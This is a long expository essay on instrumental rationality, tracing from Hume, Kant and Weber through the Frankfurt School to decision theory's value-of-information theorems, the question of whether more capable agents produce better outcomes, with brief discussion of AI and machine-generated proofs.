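# Instrumental rationality and the assumption that greater capability yields better outcomes

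## What the premise says and where it comes from

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means to ends, whether or not the ends are good. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. She shows instrumental rationality if she stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers, and lacks it if she takes no steps to quit.

The premise is the assumption that greater instrumental rationality produces better results for people, institutions and machines alike. Herbert Simon's *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) starts from a strong version of it, the optimistic belief that people could solve every problem if they thought hard enough and were rational enough. Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research, left it to historians to decide whether this optimism was as widespread in the eighteenth century as is often supposed,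 and he thought the hopes of his own time were far more modest. A milder form of the belief is still hard to give up, partly because one version of it is almost trivially true.

### Three meanings of "better"

A landlord wants long-standing tenants out of a building so that he can sell it empty, but he has no good legal ground for evicting them. If his lawyer became much better at her job, she would find procedural openings, time her filings so that the tenants could not afford to respond, and draft settlement offers that frightened people would sign. Would her greater skill make the outcome better?

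- By the lawyer's own goals, yes. She wants to win, get paid and attract clients, and skill helps with all of that.
- By the goals of the landlord who employs her, probably, as long as her interests line up with his. If she bills by the hour, skill may also make her better at stretching out a case that she could have closed in a week.
- For everyone affected, tenants included, no. The building empties faster than it would have under a clumsy lawyer.

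If the same lawyer represents a client with a just cause, the three answers may well agree. Her skill is the same in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference.

The claim that greater capability is better for the agent is nearly true by definition. Capability here means how well an agent can bring about the states it aims at across many situations, so a more capable agent tends to get more of what it aims at. The claim is not strictly true by definition because good choices sometimes turn out badly, and because an agent can reason correctly from a false belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol that she believes is gin. Her intentions fit her beliefs, but the drink would still poison her.

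The claim that greater capability is better for everyone is instead a prediction about the world, and it depends on what the capable agents want. Later critics mostly object that people accept the premise in the sense that is hard to deny and then rely on it in the sense that needs evidence.

An end, or final goal, is what an agent pursues for its own sake. A means is what it pursues for the sake of something else. Philosophers use the word "means" broadly, to cover causes (flicking a switch to light a room), parts (playing one measure of a sonata to play the whole) and preliminary steps (registering for a conference to attend it). Optimisation is searching among options for the one that scores highest on some objective. The true objective is what the people concerned actually want, or what is actually good. A proxy is a measurable stand-in that the agent optimises in its place. A law firm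 that wants its clients well served but rewards its lawyers for hours billed has replaced the true objective with a proxy, and a lawyer who drags out a case is optimising that proxy well.

Let A be the set of actions open to an agent, U the objective it works from, and W a measure of how good the result is for everyone affected. An ideal optimiser picks the action in A with the highest expected U. A more capable agent can search more of A and predict consequences more accurately, so it should reach a higher expected U. This doesn't imply a higher expected W unless U and W rise together over the actions within the agent's reach. If some actions score very high on U and very low on W, a better search makes them easier to find.

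The premise is a simplified version of what economists call subjective expected utility theory. Simon describes the theory as having four components: a utility function that ranks every possible future, a complete set of alternatives, a probability distribution over the outcomes of each alternative, and a rule to choose the alternative with the highest expected utility. Simon thought no real person could carry this out. He also pointed out that the theory assumes the values in the utility function without explaining where they come from.

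### From practical wisdom to Hume's passions

Part of the reason the slide comes so easily seems to be that "rational" once meant more than it does in economics today. According to *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions*, Aristotle and his followers thought full rationality required both deliberating well about means and choosing ends with practical wisdom. In that sense, even the most ambitious form of the premise is fairly safe, since an agent would count as more rational partly because its ends were wiser. From Thomas Hobbes and David Hume onwards, the concept narrowed to finding the best means to any end, wise or unwise. The everyday sense is still broader, and the encyclopedia entry *Rationality* counts sensible goals as part of it. So a listener who hears that a person or a machine has become more rational may assume that its goals are wiser, when the speaker has evidence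 only that it has become better at achieving them.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the narrow view its slogan when he called reason the "slave of the passions" in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40; Book 2, Part 3, Section 3). He argues that reason discovers truth and falsehood, so it can correct beliefs, which purport to represent the world and can be true or false. Passions, his word for desires and emotions generally, do not represent anything. He calls a passion an "original existence", which can be neither true nor false and so cannot conflict with reason. He concludes that he could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason.

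Hume allows people to call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that will not work, but even then he puts the fault in the belief. Suppose a driver who wants to get to Memphis stays on a highway that does not go there. On Hume's account, his belief about the highway is unreasonable, but his intention to stay on it is not. Better reasoning would correct his route, but it would not change his destination unless he had picked Memphis because of a factual mistake about the place. A fair amount of bad conduct does rest on factual mistakes, and more knowledge would help in those cases. But correcting such mistakes is the only way Hume's argument allows better reasoning to lead to better ends.

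Scholars disagree about whether Hume held the view that now goes by his name. The idea that rational action is just the efficient satisfaction of one's desires is now common in economics and decision theory, and Adrian Piper's *Hume on Rational Final Ends* traces it to Book II of the *Treatise*. Piper also reports that many Hume scholars deny he held it, because they find an account of rational final ends in his discussion of the calm passions. Robert Sugden (2021) instead reads Hume's theory of mind as implying that the concept of rationality does not apply to choices at all. If that is right, even a gross failure to take the means to one's ends involves no failure of reason, which is hard to accept. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who wants to live and knows that the window is his only escape, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. The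 man has no false beliefs, but he still looks clearly irrational.

### Kant's hypothetical imperative

Immanuel Kant put the missing requirement into words in his *Groundwork* (1785). A hypothetical imperative commands an action as a means to something else the agent wills, as in "if you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test". Someone who drops the plan of going to law school can ignore the command. A categorical imperative, such as the command to help someone who is drowning nearby, holds whatever the agent's ends happen to be. Kant thought the hypothetical sort needed little explanation: whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs what he does. (Later philosophers amend this to the means he believes indispensable, since there is nothing incoherent about failing to take a means one has never heard of.)

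Kant acknowledged that this principle is neutral about ends. A doctor who will not take the steps needed to cure his patient fails in the same way as a poisoner who will not take the steps needed to kill his victim. Kant departed from the view now called Humean by holding that rationality has a second part, the moral law, which forbids the poisoner's project outright.

The principle can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, the poisoner wills the death, so reason requires him to get the poison, and the hypothetical imperative then commands what the categorical one forbids. On a wide reading, reason requires only that he either get the poison or give up the murder. Philosophers still argue over which reading is Kant's, and the wide one fits badly with some of what he wrote about how the two kinds of imperative differ. The wide reading is still useful for judging the premise, because it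 shows that the poisoner can become more coherent by either carrying out the murder or abandoning it, and that coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Coherence and having a reason

Philosophers now distinguish two meanings of the question "what would it be rational to do?" It can mean what would make a person's attitudes and actions fit together, or what she actually has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an everyday example of attitudes that don't fit together. Someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on her bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike.

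A person's attitudes can fit together perfectly even when the action they lead to is monstrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who most wants to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes cohere. He even ought to intend it if reasons derive from desires, though presumably not if they derive from what is independently valuable. A more capable madman would find the button sooner, get past the guards, and check that the launch system works. Each of these is an improvement by the standard of his own goals, but one that everyone else should fear.

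Some philosophers deny that merely having an end gives a person any reason to pursue it. Joseph Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, considers the idea that a would-be murderer cannot create a reason to poison his victim by setting out to do so. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) describes a similar worry, known as bootstrapping. If intending an end supplied a reason for the means, people could create reasons at will for things they otherwise had no reason to do. Kurt Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further and argues that philosophy can do without instrumental rationality as a separate norm.

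Raz's positive view comes close to a defensible version of the premise. He compares rational capacities to eyesight. It is good for them to work properly because they then tend to lead a person to do what she has reason to do, but that doesn't make their working properly good on every occasion. If someone is unalterably set on killing his boss, nothing is gained by his doing it efficiently. So skill with means is worth having on the whole, provided that the agent's ends are mostly decent.

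### Whether ends can be irrational

*Practical Reason* (R. Jay Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) defines practical reason as the general human capacity to settle by reflection what one is to do. Christoph Fehige's *Instrumentalism* defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends themselves cannot. Bertrand Russell took this view in a 1954 passage that opens David Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (2008). He defined reason as the choice of the right means and added, "It has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends."

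The doctrine has a natural appeal because it is hard to see what could support a practical conclusion except that it serves a goal or desire the person already has. Elijah Millgram's *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991) raises this challenge in order to attack the doctrine. James Dreier has a more technical argument, adapted from Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Adding more premises never moves the tortoise, and acquiring one more end likewise cannot move someone who refuses to infer from ends to means. Dreier concludes that people must accept instrumental rationality before they can respond to any reasons, and that the only ultimate reasons are therefore instrumental. The second step looks weak because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a disposition might be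 indispensable for having reasons without settling what those reasons are.

Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle depends on other principles, because unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends, there can be no requirement to take the means to them. This seems a serious problem for anyone who thinks practical reason consists only of passing reasons from ends to means, since there would then be no reasons to pass on. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks desires supply those reasons.

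The two camps are also closer in everyday cases than their slogans suggest, because most of the goals people state are means to other goals. Simon gives the example of living within one's income. The rule sounds unobjectionable on its own, but he notes that a student may do well to borrow to finish a degree. Even a strict instrumentalist can criticise a goal like this by asking whether it serves or obstructs other goals. The two camps disagree about the goals that remain after all such criticism.

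If Russell is right, no amount of reasoning skill will correct a final goal that contains no factual error, so an agent's good conduct has to come from something other than reasoning skill. If Kant or Korsgaard is right, a fully rational agent would also have defensible ends, but defending the premise would still require showing that an agent that gets better at choosing means also gets better at choosing ends. Max Weber's classification of types of action separates these two parts of rationality. In AI safety, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary more or less independently.

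### Reason for hire, and rationality as winning

Simon bluntly calls reason "wholly instrumental" and says it can help us reach our goals but cannot choose them. He compares it to a hired gun, available for whatever goals we have, good or bad. Like Hume, he argues that no conclusion about what someone should do follows validly from purely factual premises, so at least one "should" has to come from outside the reasoning. Bounded rationality, Simon's alternative to expected utility theory, allows for limited knowledge and computing power but still takes goals as given. Lorraine Daston (2015), in *Simon and the Sirens*, describes it as a search for the most efficient means to a given end, which need not be the best means.

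Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose essays shaped the online rationalist community, reached a similar position in the late 2000s by equating rationality with winning. He was partly criticizing people who follow an approved procedure, do predictably badly and still call themselves rational. By winning he meant achieving whatever one values, which may or may not include other people's welfare. In this sense of the word, a more rational agent gets results that are better by its own values, almost by definition.

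Simon tested his version on an extreme case, Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, which he suggested reading analytically, as if preparing for a debate. Most readers will reject many of its alleged facts, above all the claim that Jews and Marxists caused Europe's economic troubles. If they grant those facts for the sake of argument, though, much of the Nazi programme is consistent with the aim of security and welfare for the German people, which few would call evil in itself. Some of the horror therefore comes from false beliefs, which better reasoning from better evidence could in principle correct. The rest comes from Hitler's values, in particular how sharply he divided "we" from "they" and his willingness to do anything to "them" for "our" benefit. Simon judged the book's reasoning to be no better or worse than that of most writing meant to persuade. He concluded that the main defence against Nazism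 was that other people held different values and different beliefs about the facts, and that reason could not have been the main defence.

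## The critique of reason confined to means, from Weber to Habermas, 1917–1981

The German sociologist Max Weber sorted human action into four types, distinguishing skill with means from commitment to ends. He set out the types in *The Fundamental Concepts of Sociology*, the opening chapter of *Economy and Society*, which his widow published after he died in 1920.

- Action is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when a person weighs ends, means and side effects, relying on expectations about how things and other people will behave.
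- Action is value-rational (*wertrational*) when a person acts from a conscious belief in the worth of the act itself, whatever its chances of success. Weber's examples include acting from duty, honour or loyalty to a cause.
- Affectual action comes from feeling, such as an impulse to take revenge.
- Traditional action comes from habit, and Weber thought that most everyday action was close to this type.

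Two builders might refuse to bribe a planning official for different reasons. One has worked out that she would probably get caught, while the other thinks bribery is wrong and would refuse even if it meant losing his business. If the first builder becomes better at calculating, she may find a safe way to pay, but the second isn't looking for one. Weber noted that unconditional commitment always seems irrational from an instrumental point of view, because the more devoted a person is to a value, the less the consequences influence him. Making people more instrumentally rational could therefore weaken some of the commitments that keep their conduct decent, though it could also weaken fanaticism.

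Weber's instrumental type is broader than Hume's account of reason because it includes weighing one end against another. But Weber described only two ways to weigh them. A person can choose between her ends by some absolute value, in which case only her choice of means is instrumentally rational. Or she can take her wants as given, rank them by urgency and satisfy as many as possible in that order. She could never learn from this ranking that her most urgent want is a bad one. Weber did not think real people were pure calculators, since he regarded action with no relation to fundamental values as a limiting case.

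### Formal and substantive rationality

Stephen Kalberg, in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, finds four types of rationality in Weber's work and complains that commentators have usually narrowed the idea. Two of them, formal and substantive rationality, bear on the premise. An economy is formally rational to the extent that people can and do calculate their actions in numbers. It is substantively rational to the extent that it provides some group of people with enough goods, judged by some set of ultimate values. Weber left those values open, so the standard could be social equality, the privileges of an upper class or the military power of a state.

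The American sociologist Talcott Parsons explains why formal and substantive rationality diverge in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English edition of this part of Weber's work. Money lets a firm compare labour, machines and raw materials on a single scale, which makes exact calculation possible. But prices emerge from competition between parties with conflicting interests, so they do not measure need. Exact accounting also works best when a firm has strict discipline and secure control over its premises, equipment and labour. Firms produce for people who can pay, and Parsons adds that a competitive market tends to make incomes more unequal over time. The gap between need and purchasing power can therefore widen even when everyone's accounts are in order.

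A drug company with flawless accounts can work out that a baldness treatment for rich customers will earn more than a cure for a parasite that infects people with no money. Better accounting makes the company surer about choosing the baldness treatment, but it doesn't show that the choice is a bad one.

Weber did not conclude that people should calculate less. According to Parsons, he thought central planners could never allocate a complex society's resources with full rationality, partly because the prices they assigned would be too arbitrary to calculate with. Abolishing the market for the sake of equality might therefore leave planners unable to tell what anything really cost.

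### Bureaucracy as a means for any ruler

Weber's account of bureaucracy shows how an organisation can become much more efficient without changing its purpose. Suppose the king's cousins run a tax office, keep the files at home and pocket part of what they collect. A reformer replaces them with qualified, salaried, full-time officials who follow written rules and answer to a superior. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, lists several such features, including the strict separation of an official's household from his profession, and adds that officials must be neutral towards both the public and policymakers. Weber thought this kind of administration was technically superior to every other in precision, speed and cost. The reformed office will collect more tax with fewer mistakes, but the king still decides whether the money pays for hospitals or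 an invasion.

According to *Max Weber*, an essay on this part of his work, bureaucracy is a means that monarchy, aristocracy and democracy can all use, so it does not belong beside them on the ancient list of forms of government. In *Economy and Society*, Weber gave the example of a military invader, who can keep a country's officials at work by replacing only the people at the top, since everyone, including the invader, has an interest in the administration continuing. He also observed that when Bismarck left office, the ministers Bismarck had made dependent on him carried on as though nothing much had happened.

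Real bureaucracies are less obedient than this. Kamenka (1989), in *Bureaucracy*, takes the core meaning to be a staff that efficiently carries out policies dictated from outside, but notes that the word has also come to mean red tape, delay and reluctance to decide. Weber observed, in a passage reprinted as *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* (1922), that secure posts, orderly promotion and pensions encourage officials to become a distinct status group. An official who fights to protect his department's budget may be pursuing an end that nobody assigned him. Fixing these faults would make the office better at a task that someone else still chooses.

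### What science cannot settle

Weber (1919), in *Science as a Vocation*, drew a similar line around his own profession. The work began as a lecture in Munich, which Tribe (2018), in *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"*, dates to 1917. Weber accepted Tolstoy's complaint that science cannot tell people "What shall we do and how shall we live?" and asked what use science could still be. (The German word he used for science, *Wissenschaft*, also covers history, law and the other humanities.)

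One of Weber's examples is medicine, which presupposes that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering as far as they can. A doctor may keep a dying patient alive even when the patient begs to die. Better medicine would help the doctor do this, but medical knowledge does not settle whether the patient's life is worth living. Likewise, a lawyer can say which legal rule will produce a given result, but jurisprudence can't establish that there ought to be law at all.

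Weber thought that ultimate values conflict and that science could not decide between them, however far research advanced, so each person had to choose. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus tells people not to resist evil, whereas a rival ethic of dignity requires them to resist it or share the blame if it wins. Weber also mocked the belief that technical mastery of life leads to happiness, which he attributed to "a few big children in university chairs or editorial offices".

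Weber still gave reasoning a substantial role. In his view, a scholar can tell someone what means her goal requires, what side effects to expect, and which ultimate position her practical stand is consistent with. She may abandon the goal if she finds the necessary means repugnant.

Weber also doubted that people know more about their own lives as their society's mastery grows. A streetcar passenger usually has no idea how the car moves and simply relies on it. In Weber's account, people have instead come to believe that they could find out if they wished, and that they can in principle master everything by calculation. He called this the disenchantment of the world.

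### Horkheimer's argument

The philosopher Max Horkheimer helped to found the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists who combined Marxism with philosophy and empirical research. He admired the Weber school's description of bureaucracy but thought Weber had given up too early on rational insight into ends. Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers once held that reason could judge ends. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists all believed in a rational order in the world itself, and they called a life reasonable to the degree that it fitted this order. They treated calculation about means as a limited part of reason. Horkheimer's name for the whole conception is objective reason.
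2. Critical thinking gradually destroyed this conception. Thinkers used reason to expose myths as human inventions, and eventually applied the same treatment to the idea of an objective good.
3. What remains is subjective reason, the ability to calculate probabilities and fit means to a given end. On this view, nobody can call one aim more reasonable than another unless both are means to some further aim.
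4. Something other than reason must therefore fix people's ends. They take some purposes for granted out of habit and settle others by preference, or by a contest of interests in which economic power counts heavily.
5. Better reasoning then serves whichever ends prevail, good or bad.

His main example is democracy. Many people once accepted institutions based on human rights because these were useful for controlling governments and keeping the peace. But powerful economic groups might later find a dictatorship more useful. If reason covers only means, it gives no grounds for objecting, and the groups would be "simply foolish" to pass up a real chance of success. The only rational warning they could be given is that the plan might hurt their own interests. Horkheimer had already written in *The End of Reason* (1941) that reason, understood as fitting means to ends, was as indispensable to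 modern warfare as to business.

*Eclipse of Reason* also makes a more ambitious claim, that reason confined to means eventually becomes worse even at choosing means. Horkheimer compares it to a razor blade sharpened until it is too thin to cut. This prediction about capability has held up poorly. Engineers, statisticians and programmers have become far better at choosing means since 1947 without first recovering a theory of objective ends.

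### From mastery of nature to mastery of people

Horkheimer and Adorno, in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, tried to show how cultural progress turns into its opposite. They began the book in 1942, in exile in the United States, and drew on American society, Homer and the Marquis de Sade. They argued that people, fearing nature, first tried to influence it through magic and myth, and that science continued the effort more successfully by treating each thing as a specimen that anyone could measure, predict and exchange for another.

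But people are part of nature too. To master its surroundings, a society has to organise labour, and it comes to handle workers much as it handles materials, by counting, scheduling and replacing them. Individuals also have to suppress their own impulses when these interfere with work and survival. The book illustrates this with Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens but not go to them, while his crew do the rowing with wax in their ears. On this account, people sought power over nature to be free of fear and want, but they give up much of what they wanted that freedom for.

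Techniques for controlling things can also be used on people, as a factory clock or a card index of the population shows. The claim that mastery of nature must lead to domination is much harder to support, and a reading of Homer can't establish it. A machine that lets an owner drive his workers harder could also let them go home earlier, and which happens seems to depend on who decides how to use it.

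### Marcuse and Habermas on technical reason

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, argued in a 1964 paper on Weber, and in *One-Dimensional Man* of the same year, that particular interests shape technology from the start, so domination is part of its construction rather than a later use of a neutral tool. Weber's own work partly supports this, since he held that exact accounting requires firm discipline and secure control over labour. Marcuse objected that Weber presented this arrangement as rationality in general, when it was the rationality of one kind of society.

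An assembly line that lets managers set its speed from an office embodies a decision about who commands whom. An engineer who makes the line run faster carries out that decision, even if she has no political views. If Marcuse is right, improving the means advances one particular set of ends, so it is misleading to say that the engineer provides "better means to whatever you want." His argument is most persuasive for factories and offices, where designers arrange people as well as materials, and less persuasive for a vaccine or a bicycle.

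Jürgen Habermas, a younger philosopher of the same school, answered Marcuse in a 1968 essay, *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. He argued that technology extends what people do with their hands, legs, senses and brains to stay alive. Any society that lives by work will need action that aims at success and follows technical rules, so he saw no wholly different technology for a freer society to adopt. Instrumental action is legitimate in this sphere, and improving it is real progress. He objected to officials presenting questions about how people should live together as technical problems. Engineers can calculate how high to build a dam, but if a government also treats whether to flood a village as an engineering question, it takes that decision away from the people who live there.

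In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas described a kind of reason that can judge ends. When people talk in order to reach an understanding, each speaker implicitly claims that what he says is true, that it is right by norms the others could accept, and that he means it. A listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker must give reasons for it. Communicative rationality is the capacity to settle disagreements by the better argument. Habermas contrasts this with strategic action, in which a speaker treats others as obstacles or instruments and influences them through threats, rewards or deception.

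The landlord's lawyer from the earlier example acts strategically when she frightens tenants into signing. In a communicative process, the landlord would have to defend his plan to the tenants with reasons they could accept, and he might fail. Habermas accepted that money and administrative power could coordinate much of the economy and the state without this kind of discussion, but he objected when they spread into areas such as schools, families and public debate, which depend on people understanding one another.

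Habermas's proposal has weaknesses, because people can agree on something that is wrong, and some of those affected, such as infants and future generations, cannot take part in the argument. Persuasion is also a capability, so a speaker who gets better at it may get better at passing off strategy as honest argument. Habermas still shows how people could reason about ends without Plato's cosmic order. But the improvement depends on their willingness to give reasons and respond to them, and that willingness doesn't automatically grow with their skill at getting what they want.

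### Does the critique show harm?

Horkheimer's five steps show, at most, that better means do not guarantee better outcomes. A ministry that can efficiently organise a deportation can also efficiently organise a vaccination campaign. The argument concerns who sets the agent's objective U, and it does not show that U usually diverges from the general good W.

The claim that better means make things worse needs a further premise, and the Frankfurt School offered several. Horkheimer thought the interests that prevailed in his time were mostly those of powerful economic groups. That may be true of some places and periods, but it would change if power were distributed differently. Better means might also change how power is distributed, by giving the people at the top more control. This seems the most serious argument for harm, because each improvement could then make the next ruler harder to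 remove. It still needs historical evidence, since cheap printing and contraception also gave power to people who had little. Weber's work suggests a less obvious danger, that organisations will favour ends they can measure over ends they can't.

Horkheimer also weakens his contrast with the past by admitting that reason "has never really directed social reality". If so, the loss of belief in objective reason cannot explain much of the cruelty he wanted to explain, because societies that held the belief were also cruel.

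A more basic objection is that Horkheimer never establishes the objective reason whose loss he regrets. He says himself that its central concepts sound mythological today, and in his own history critical thinking dissolves them. He mostly lists unwelcome consequences of living without it. For instance, he claims that Bertrand Russell, who denied that ethical judgments can be true in the way factual ones are, would have to regard the evil he saw as an illusion to be consistent. This doesn't follow. A person can believe that horror at torture comes from human attitudes and still feel it, act on it and join others who share it. Such people could strongly resist the dictators in Horkheimer's example, even if they couldn't refute them. Simon's account of the defence against Nazism rests on this kind of shared value.

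Habermas raised a different objection in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He argued that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* relies on the same standards of reason it calls corrupt. If all reason is an instrument of domination, then so is the reasoning in that book, and readers have no grounds to trust it.

Whether Habermas's charge of self-contradiction succeeds depends on how total the critique of reason in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* was. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends the book by pointing to its stated aim of preparing a positive conception of enlightenment free of "blind domination". The essay also quotes Adorno blaming a lack of rationality, in which society perfects its calculating apparatus and neglects the goal of a rational human order. On this reading, Horkheimer and Adorno wanted more reason, and Habermas's charge does not apply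 to them. But they then needed an account of the fuller reason that could identify a rational human order, which they never fully developed. Habermas tried to supply one with his theory of communication.

### The critique in recent writing on AI

Berry (2025), in *AI Sprints*, applies the old argument to researchers who use language models to interpret their material. He imagines a researcher asking a model to sort interviews about insecure work into themes. The model returns labels such as "financial stress" and "wellbeing", which seem sensible but leave out questions about capitalism and power. The researcher finishes her coding faster but adopts, without noticing, a view of the subject that was common in the model's training text. Berry links this danger to Horkheimer and Adorno's complaint that quantification erases differences of quality. He makes their argument more concrete by identifying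 training text as a source of the hidden framing. His example is hypothetical, so it does not show how often this happens.

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Gamburd (2026) responds to a proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. The proof is meant to show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand software agents produced the 166-page text in 88 hours, along with 616,000 lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As far as Gamburd could tell, no human had read the whole proof.

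In 1947 Horkheimer was already worried about this separation of results from understanding. He noted that mathematical symbols let people carry out complicated operations without doing the thinking behind them, and he considered this practice essential to industry but dangerous as a general habit of mind. Gamburd explains how training AI systems to prove theorems could widen the separation. The reward that matters most in this training is the proof checker's verdict, and the checker tests only validity. Nothing in the training favours proofs that people can follow, so he expects more capable systems to produce proofs that no one could understand in a lifetime.

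This argument assumes only that mathematicians want understanding as well as certainty, and that training rewards only one of the two. It doesn't depend on Horkheimer's history of reason or on objective ends. The unreadable proofs are still a forecast, and Gamburd grants that people can presumably read the September text. He also describes a machine-assisted proof from August, by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, on the same general programme. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

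## What decision theory proves about more information and more options, 1944–1971

While Horkheimer and his colleagues argued from history, philosophy and Homer, mathematicians and economists were proving a narrow version of the premise within expected utility theory. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. One of these conditions is that an agent that prefers apples to pears and pears to plums also prefers apples to plums. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where the agent has to rely on its own degrees of belief, or credences. The theory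 does not restrict what the agent wants, so the madman with the launch button could meet every condition.

Suppose a drug company has money for one project. It can repackage an old painkiller, which will earn 4 whatever happens, or develop a new treatment. The treatment will earn 10 if the disease mostly affects people who can pay and nothing if it mostly affects people who can't. The company thinks the two equally likely, so the treatment's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. This is more than the painkiller's 4, so the company develops the treatment.

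Now someone offers the company a free, perfectly reliable survey of the patients. The company will develop the treatment and earn 10 if they are rich, or switch to the painkiller and earn 4 if they are poor. Before opening the survey, the company can expect to earn ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, which is 2 more than it could expect without the survey.

### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should make new observations if a probability can already be correct relative to the evidence in hand. The British statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, proving that an agent who looks at free evidence before choosing can never expect to do worse than one who chooses straight away, and can expect to do better if the evidence might change the choice.

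The proof compares two ways of choosing. Here e is a possible finding, P(e) is its probability, and U(a | e) is the expected utility of act a after the agent learns e.

- Without the information, the agent must choose one act for all findings. The best it can expect is the maximum over acts a of Σ P(e) U(a | e).
- With the information, it can choose a different act for each finding. It can then expect Σ P(e) × (the maximum over a of U(a | e)).

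The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because an informed agent could always ignore the finding and do what it would have done without it.

In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) argues that the real contribution was a definition that precedes the theorem. Under this definition, the value of a set of credences in a given situation is the utility of the act it leads the agent to pick. A weather forecast is therefore worth having before a walk to the shops only because it might change whether the walker takes an umbrella.

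Others reached the result before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an article that Hosiasson published in 1931. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he left unpublished when he died in 1930, also proves that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem beyond what Good claimed, to agents who learn nothing for certain and only shift their credences, as someone might after glimpsing a coat in poor light.

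Extra options also cannot lower the value an agent can expect from its best choice. Adding a number to a set cannot lower the set's highest number, and an agent can ignore an option it doesn't want. If a rival offers the drug company 6 for its laboratory, the company without a survey can now expect 6 instead of 5, while an offer of 3 would leave that figure at 5. Together, the results on information and options cover both of a more capable agent's advantages, better prediction and wider search.

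### The same survey by a different measure

In the theorem, each act's score is calculated from the agent's own utilities. Suppose the true value of each project, counting patients as well as shareholders, is as follows.

| | Patients are rich | Patients are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment: company's utility | 10 | 0 |
| Treatment: true value | 6 | 8 |
| Painkiller: company's utility | 4 | 4 |
| Painkiller: true value | 4 | 4 |

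Without the survey, the company develops the treatment, for an expected true value of ½ × 6 + ½ × 8 = 7. With the survey, it develops the treatment if patients are rich and sells the painkiller if they are poor, for an expected true value of ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5. The survey raises the company's own expectation from 5 to 7 but lowers the expected true value from 7 to 5, even though the company reasons perfectly in both cases.

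The survey changes the decision only when the patients are poor, so only that column matters. Suppose the treatment were worth 1 to poor patients instead of 8, perhaps because most of them live too far from a clinic to finish the course. The company's utilities would still be a bad guide to true value, but the survey would now raise true value from 3.5 to 5. An agent with the wrong objective therefore does harm with better information only if the changes of plan it prompts are bad ones on balance. (Goodhart's law concerns what happens when an agent pushes hard on a flawed measure.)

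### Four conditions

Even by the agent's own measure, the theorem depends on several assumptions.

- There is one agent, and nobody else acts differently because it has the information or the option.
- The information is free. It costs no money, time or effort, and learning it does not change how well any act turns out.
- The agent updates correctly, by moving to the credences it previously held conditional on what it has now learned, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility.
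- The agent's preferences are stable, so that it has the same utilities when it acts as when it decided whether to look.

Cost is the easiest to deal with. The survey is worth 2 to the drug company, so paying 3 for it would leave the company with an expected 4, less than the 5 it could have had without the survey. Getting information can also do harm that isn't financial. Opening the oven to check on a soufflé may make it collapse, and learning how a detective novel ends can spoil the reader's enjoyment of it.

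*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as he stated it and examines what his proof assumes. Wheeler describes the usual reply that, in apparent exceptions, learning has a hidden drawback. This reply saves the theorem but makes it less useful, because anyone applying it must first know that learning has no such drawback.

Mistakes in updating can also reverse the result. Suppose the drug company hires a free consultant instead of using the survey and believes he is right nine times out of ten. It plans to develop the treatment if he reports rich patients and sell the painkiller if he reports poor ones, and it expects to earn 6.5. In fact he is guessing, so the company is equally likely to earn 10 or 4 when the patients are rich, and 4 or 0 when they are poor. It averages 4.5, less than the 5 it would have averaged without him.

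The company still expected to benefit, because the theorem uses the agent's credences whether or not they are accurate. But if the manager knows that the consultant is guessing and that she will find him persuasive anyway, she can foresee the drop to 4.5 and is better off skipping the meeting.

### When other people respond

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can slow every driver down. Tittel works through a simple version in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, with 4,000 drivers who all have the same start and destination.

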